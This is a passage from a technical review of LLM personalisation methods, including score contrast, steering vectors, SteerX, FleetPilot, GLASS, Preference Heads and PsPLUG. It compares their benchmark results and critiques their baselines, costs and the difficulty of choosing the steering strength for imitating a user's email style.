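| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.3 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A higher α helps only where the model picks up too little from the examples. The weak results of prompting in most imitation tests suggest that this is common. If a person opens 60% of their emails with "Hi" and the model has already learned this from the examples, α = 1 gives the right mix and α = 4 exaggerates the habit.

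The formula also amplifies facts from the old emails. Suppose the reply begins with "Hi" and the next word should be "Ana", which has a probability of 0.95 with or without the emails. "Marta", a name from several old emails, has a probability of 0.0001 without them and 0.01 with them. The emails make "Marta" 100 times as likely, so at α = 2 its weight is 0.0001 × 100² = 1, slightly more than the 0.95 for "Ana". The model would then greet the wrong person about half the time. Contrastive decoding, a related method from 2022, guards against such errors by excluding tokens that have less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

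### From separate classifiers to the model itself

Earlier methods used additional models to control the output. PPLM, from 2019, attached a small classifier for a property such as positive sentiment to GPT-2. At each step, it shifted the model's activations in the direction that raised the classifier's score. FUDGE, from 2021, changed only the output probabilities. Its classifier predicted from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have the property:

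p(t | x, property) ∝ p(t | x) × p(property | x, t)

GeDi (2020) made a similar correction using a small language model as the classifier. DExperts (2021) used two models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text, such as toxic comments. It added the difference between their scores to the scores of a larger model.

For personal style, these methods would need a classifier or a pair of models for each user. Score contrast doesn't, because Bayes' rule gives

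p(t | x, H) / p(t | x) = p(H | x, t) / p(H | x)

The right-hand side measures how much more likely the old emails become if the reply continues with t. In effect, the model itself estimates whether the same person is writing, and α sets the weight of that estimate.

Bu and colleagues use a method closer to the expert models. They compare a model with the user's adapter to the base model, so the old emails don't have to be in the prompt, but somebody has to train the adapter first.

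### Context Steering

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) applied score contrast to personalisation in *Context Steering*. The α values here are converted from their λ, which equals α − 1. They had Llama-2-7B-chat explain Newton's second law to someone who had written "I am a toddler". At α = 4, the answer began with "WOWZA!" and included stage directions about giggling. Negative values of α push the output away from the context. At α = −2, with a context about a bad school grade, the model incorrectly called the law "the law of torque" and described rotation.

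In a study with 15 participants, people rated film descriptions as more personalised when α was higher (rank correlation 0.67, with α ranging from 0 to 4). However, the context was a single sentence such as "I enjoy comedy movies", and participants did not judge whether the text sounded like a particular person. Higher values of α also changed the content. For example, the model started listing the funny elements of *Blade Runner 2049*, which isn't a comedy.

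He and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to find the strength that makes an existing text most likely. An email program could do this with a few held-out emails to choose α for each person. For this use, they recommend comparing two opposite contexts rather than a context with none, because any context also makes its own subject more likely. For emails, the equivalent would be to compare the person's old emails with a stranger's, which would cancel out whatever is common to all emails.

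### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the activations inside the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced a method called StyleVector, which would work as follows for the emails:

1. A general model writes a neutral reply to each of the 200 incoming messages.
2. The program runs the email model on each message followed by the person's real reply, then on the same message followed by the neutral one. Each time, it records the activation vector at the last token in one chosen layer.
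3. It subtracts the neutral vector from the real one for each email and averages the 200 differences to get the steering vector s.
4. While the model writes a new reply, the program adds γs to the activation in that layer at every new token, where γ is the strength.

Both replies to a message are about the same subject, so the subtraction should cancel out most of the subject matter. Averaging then shrinks anything that appears in only one email to a two-hundredth of its size, while habits that appear in every email remain.

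For Qwen2.5-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers and takes 7 KB, compared with 240 KB for the text of the emails and 5 MB for a small adapter. It is also easy to update without retraining. If the program keeps the 200 separate differences (1.4 MB), it can remove an email's influence exactly by leaving that email out of the average.

Zhang and colleagues compared StyleVector with retrieval of two texts and with rank-8 adapters, using Llama-2-7B-chat. They left out the private email tasks. These are the ROUGE-L scores, with the better of two search methods and the better of two ways to train adapters:

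| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector had the highest score on every task, though its lead on abstracts and headlines was negligible. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, about a fifth of the time needed to train an adapter. But retrieval and adapters hardly improved on the unpersonalised model here, so they were weak baselines. The scores for titles and headlines were also far below those in other studies, which suggests that the model wasn't doing these tasks properly. Some of StyleVector's gain on titles may therefore come from producing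 something more like a title.

Another problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote the neutral texts, so the difference between a person's texts and the neutral ones includes whatever separates human writing from machine writing in general. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish the two using the activations from any layer, with an AUC above 0.85. They take this as evidence that the model encodes each user's style, but the classifier would probably also succeed if the human texts came from many different people. The main experiments did not use another person's vector as a control.

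One example shows that the vector can capture a specific writing habit. A user's headlines often contained colons, as in "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". With this user's vector, the model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers removed the colons from the old headlines and recalculated the vector, the colon disappeared from the new headline.

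The vector worked best in roughly the second half of the network's 32 layers. A negative strength made the output less like the user's writing than the unpersonalised text was, and too high a strength disrupted the output.

### Separating what is personal

In the headline example, the vector also favoured words such as "tips" and "need". They could be part of the user's style or simply reflect a habit of writing advice for parents. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove the parts of a user's texts that aren't personal. For each token in an old text, they compute

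log p(token | the user's other texts) − log p(token | no texts)

and keep the token if the result exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the other texts must at least double the token's probability. A language model then turns the selected tokens into a fluent description of the user, and this description replaces the old texts when the program calculates the contrast.

They tested this on the 100 most active users for each of two tasks. Every method used the same two retrieved texts per request. These are the METEOR scores, which Zhao and colleagues treat as their main measure:

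| Method | Reviews, Qwen3-8B | Reddit posts, Qwen3-8B | Reviews, Qwen3-14B | Reddit posts, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Retrieval | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| Style vector | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Style vector with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Score contrast | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.224 |
| Score contrast with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.233 |

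The style vector did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval on Reddit posts and hardly better on reviews. Score contrast clearly helped the smaller model but did little for the larger one. SteerX added at most 0.009 to either method. The paper's claimed 57.8% improvement over no personalisation is an average of the relative gains on four measures. Most of it comes from BLEU, which measures matching word sequences and nearly tripled from a very low starting point.

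SteerX separates personal tokens from generic ones, but the personal tokens can reflect content as well as style. If someone often writes about Lisbon, their other emails make the word "Lisbon" more likely, so SteerX treats it as personal. Turning the tokens into a description also reintroduces the weaknesses of a written profile.

In a test of score contrast on Reddit posts with strengths (α) from 1.1 to 1.8, performance peaked at about 1.2 to 1.3 and then declined gradually. In the example above, that would raise the probability of "Hi" from 0.60 to no more than 0.68. But the best setting varies, and the researchers chose 1.75 for the smaller model on the same task.

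### One vector for every request

If a person's emails to clients are more formal than the neutral versions and their emails to friends are less formal, the differences partly cancel out in a single average vector. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores a separate pair of vectors for each old text. For each new request, it uses a search program to find the most relevant pairs and averages them.

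They also calculate the vectors differently. The program runs the model on an old request twice, once with relevant texts by the same user in the prompt and once with texts by strangers, and takes the difference between the activations. In the later version, described in *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user's real answer follows the prompt in both runs, and the program averages over the answer's tokens. Because the answer is the same in both runs, the difference can't come from human versus machine wording in it, as it can with StyleVector. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can still come from the subjects or lengths of the texts in the prompt.

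The program takes one vector from just after the attention step in a layer and the other from the feed-forward step that follows, and adds each back at the same point. Both papers report the same ROUGE scores for the full method, so they don't confirm each other. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for 200 users:

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 |
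| OPPU adapter | 0.178 | 0.385 |
| StyleVector | 0.169 | 0.379 |
| New contrast, one average vector | 0.174 | 0.395 |
| New contrast, vectors chosen per request | 0.177 | 0.398 |
| The same, added at two points (FleetPilot) | 0.182 | 0.399 |

All the personalised methods had examples in the prompt, so the table shows what steering adds to prompting. StyleVector added almost nothing. Choosing vectors for each request scored only 0.003 or 0.004 higher than using one average vector, so the larger improvement over StyleVector came from the new way of calculating the vectors. In a test with three groups of dissimilar headlines, adding a single vector at the end of the layer worked better for all three groups than adding vectors at two points.

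Steering needs little data. On abstracts, FleetPilot scored 0.392 with about six old texts per user and 0.397 with about 59, while OPPU scored 0.376 and 0.383. The vectors take up less than 1 MB per user, compared with 18 MB for the adapters in this test. Finding and adding the right vectors made the model about 15% slower on headlines and 6% slower on abstracts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, tested StyleVector and Fints again on Llama-3-8B, alongside their own method, GLASS. GLASS uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features of which only a few are active at once. It averages these features over the user's texts and converts the result back into a steering vector. A second vector depends on the kind of request. Every method had five old texts per user, and the ROUGE-1 scores were:

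| Method | Headlines | Paper titles | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.155 | 0.443 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| OPPU adapter | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.177 | 0.128 |
| StyleVector | 0.173 | 0.451 | 0.177 | 0.127 |
| Fints | 0.168 | 0.445 | 0.203 | 0.112 |
| GLASS | 0.187 | 0.488 | 0.174 | 0.128 |

Fints did worse than StyleVector on three of the four tasks, the reverse of what its developers found. OPPU and StyleVector were almost equal. Each new steering method tends to come first in its own developers' tests, and the ranking of the older methods varies between those tests. GPT-5 also rated how personal the texts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and no method averaged more than 2.16 on any task, which suggests that all the outputs were fairly generic by its ratings.

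### Preference Heads

None of these methods explains where in the network a user's style takes effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, propose that a few attention heads are responsible. To find them, they switch off one head at a time and measure how much less likely the user's real text becomes. They then generate text by comparing the model's scores with and without the heads that matter most:

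(1 + γ) × score with all heads − γ × score without the selected heads

This is score contrast with α = 1 + γ, except that the user's texts stay in the prompt for both runs, and attention heads are removed in one of them instead.

For most pairs of users, the most important heads had almost no overlap. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different preferences use different heads. But a ranking based on a few texts could also vary by chance, so it would help to compare the heads found in two halves of the same user's history. Their test also doesn't isolate personalisation, because a head that handles grammar or copies names from an article also makes the user's real text more likely and would score well. Measuring each head's effect with and without the user's texts in the prompt could separate these general heads from those that personalise.

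Results on writing tasks were mixed when the method was compared with three others that contrast scores, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It had the highest ROUGE-1 score on headlines and tweets with two of the three models, but the lowest on paper titles with all three. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.324 on titles, while the best of the other methods scored 0.401. The published tables don't include the ordinary prompted model, so they don't show whether any of the four methods improves on it. In a blind comparison of 100 headlines, human readers preferred the new method in 40% of cases and a method that removes the context in 34%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

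### A personal style and an instruction at the same time

Song and colleagues found that an instruction such as "warm" can override a user's own style, and they designed PsPLUG to balance the two. It places three trained vectors in front of the prompt: one shared by all users, one based on a written profile of the user, and one based on the request. The program can multiply the user's vector by a strength setting, where 0 removes it and values above 1 amplify it.

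During training, the system learns to prefer the user's real text to one that the base model wrote under the same style instruction. Unlike a steering vector, this requires training, but the provider does it once for all users. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on paper titles with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | No style instruction | Told to be warm and humorous |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.426 | 0.248 |
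| Retrieved texts | 0.459 | 0.259 |
| Written profile | 0.415 | 0.365 |
| PPlug, an earlier trained plug-in | 0.462 | 0.470 |
| PsPLUG | 0.463 | 0.476 |

The instruction reduced the advantage of retrieval over no personalisation from 0.033 to 0.011. The trained plug-ins lost nothing, but a model could score well on this test by ignoring the instruction, because the reference titles are the ones researchers gave their papers, and few of those are warm or humorous. Song and colleagues checked for this only on tweets, where human and model judges gave PsPLUG the highest scores for following the requested style.

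The effect of the strength setting depended on the instruction. Results hardly changed under "concise", but under "elaborative" they fell sharply on paper titles at high strengths. Users who want to adjust how strongly the text reflects their own voice may therefore need a different setting for each kind of request.

Score contrast can handle the same conflict without training if both prompts include the instruction and only one includes the old emails. The formula then amplifies only the difference the emails make to a reply already supposed to be warm. PsPLUG learns the same residual, but none of these experiments tested score contrast in this way.

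### Access, cost and strength

Score contrast needs the probabilities of possible next tokens and a way to choose among them. Steering also needs access to the model's activations, and Preference Heads needs access to individual attention heads, so these methods work on an open-weight model but not through an ordinary text service. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens and let developers add a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens. But that amount is added at every position, so raising the score of "Hi" would also favour it in the middle of a sentence.

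He and colleagues note that their method works with any service that returns log probabilities. But unless the service can combine the scores itself, the program has to send a separate request for each token. For a 300-token reply with all 200 emails in the prompt, the program would read the emails from the cache 300 times. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $0.024 per read, this would cost $7.20 if the model returned the necessary probabilities, compared with about four cents for an ordinary reply.

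On one's own hardware, score contrast adds a moderate amount of computation. The model processes each new token twice, once with the emails in the prompt and once without them, but the second run has a short prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B with all 200 emails, the second run adds about 38% to the operations per new token. With only four emails, it nearly doubles them. The model still has to read the old emails and keep their 3.4 GB cache. StyleVector avoids this by replacing the emails with a vector, while FleetPilot keeps some of them in the prompt.

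Choosing the steering strength is hard because common automatic checks can miss the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that stronger steering towards a personality trait made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less coherent, and that tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict when this would happen. A test of instruction following also did not detect the early signs. Steering towards an extreme personality broke coherence sooner than steering towards neutral answers. For an email writer with unusual habits, it would be sensible to start with a low strength and have someone check sample replies for wrong names, invented facts and exaggerated habits before raising it.
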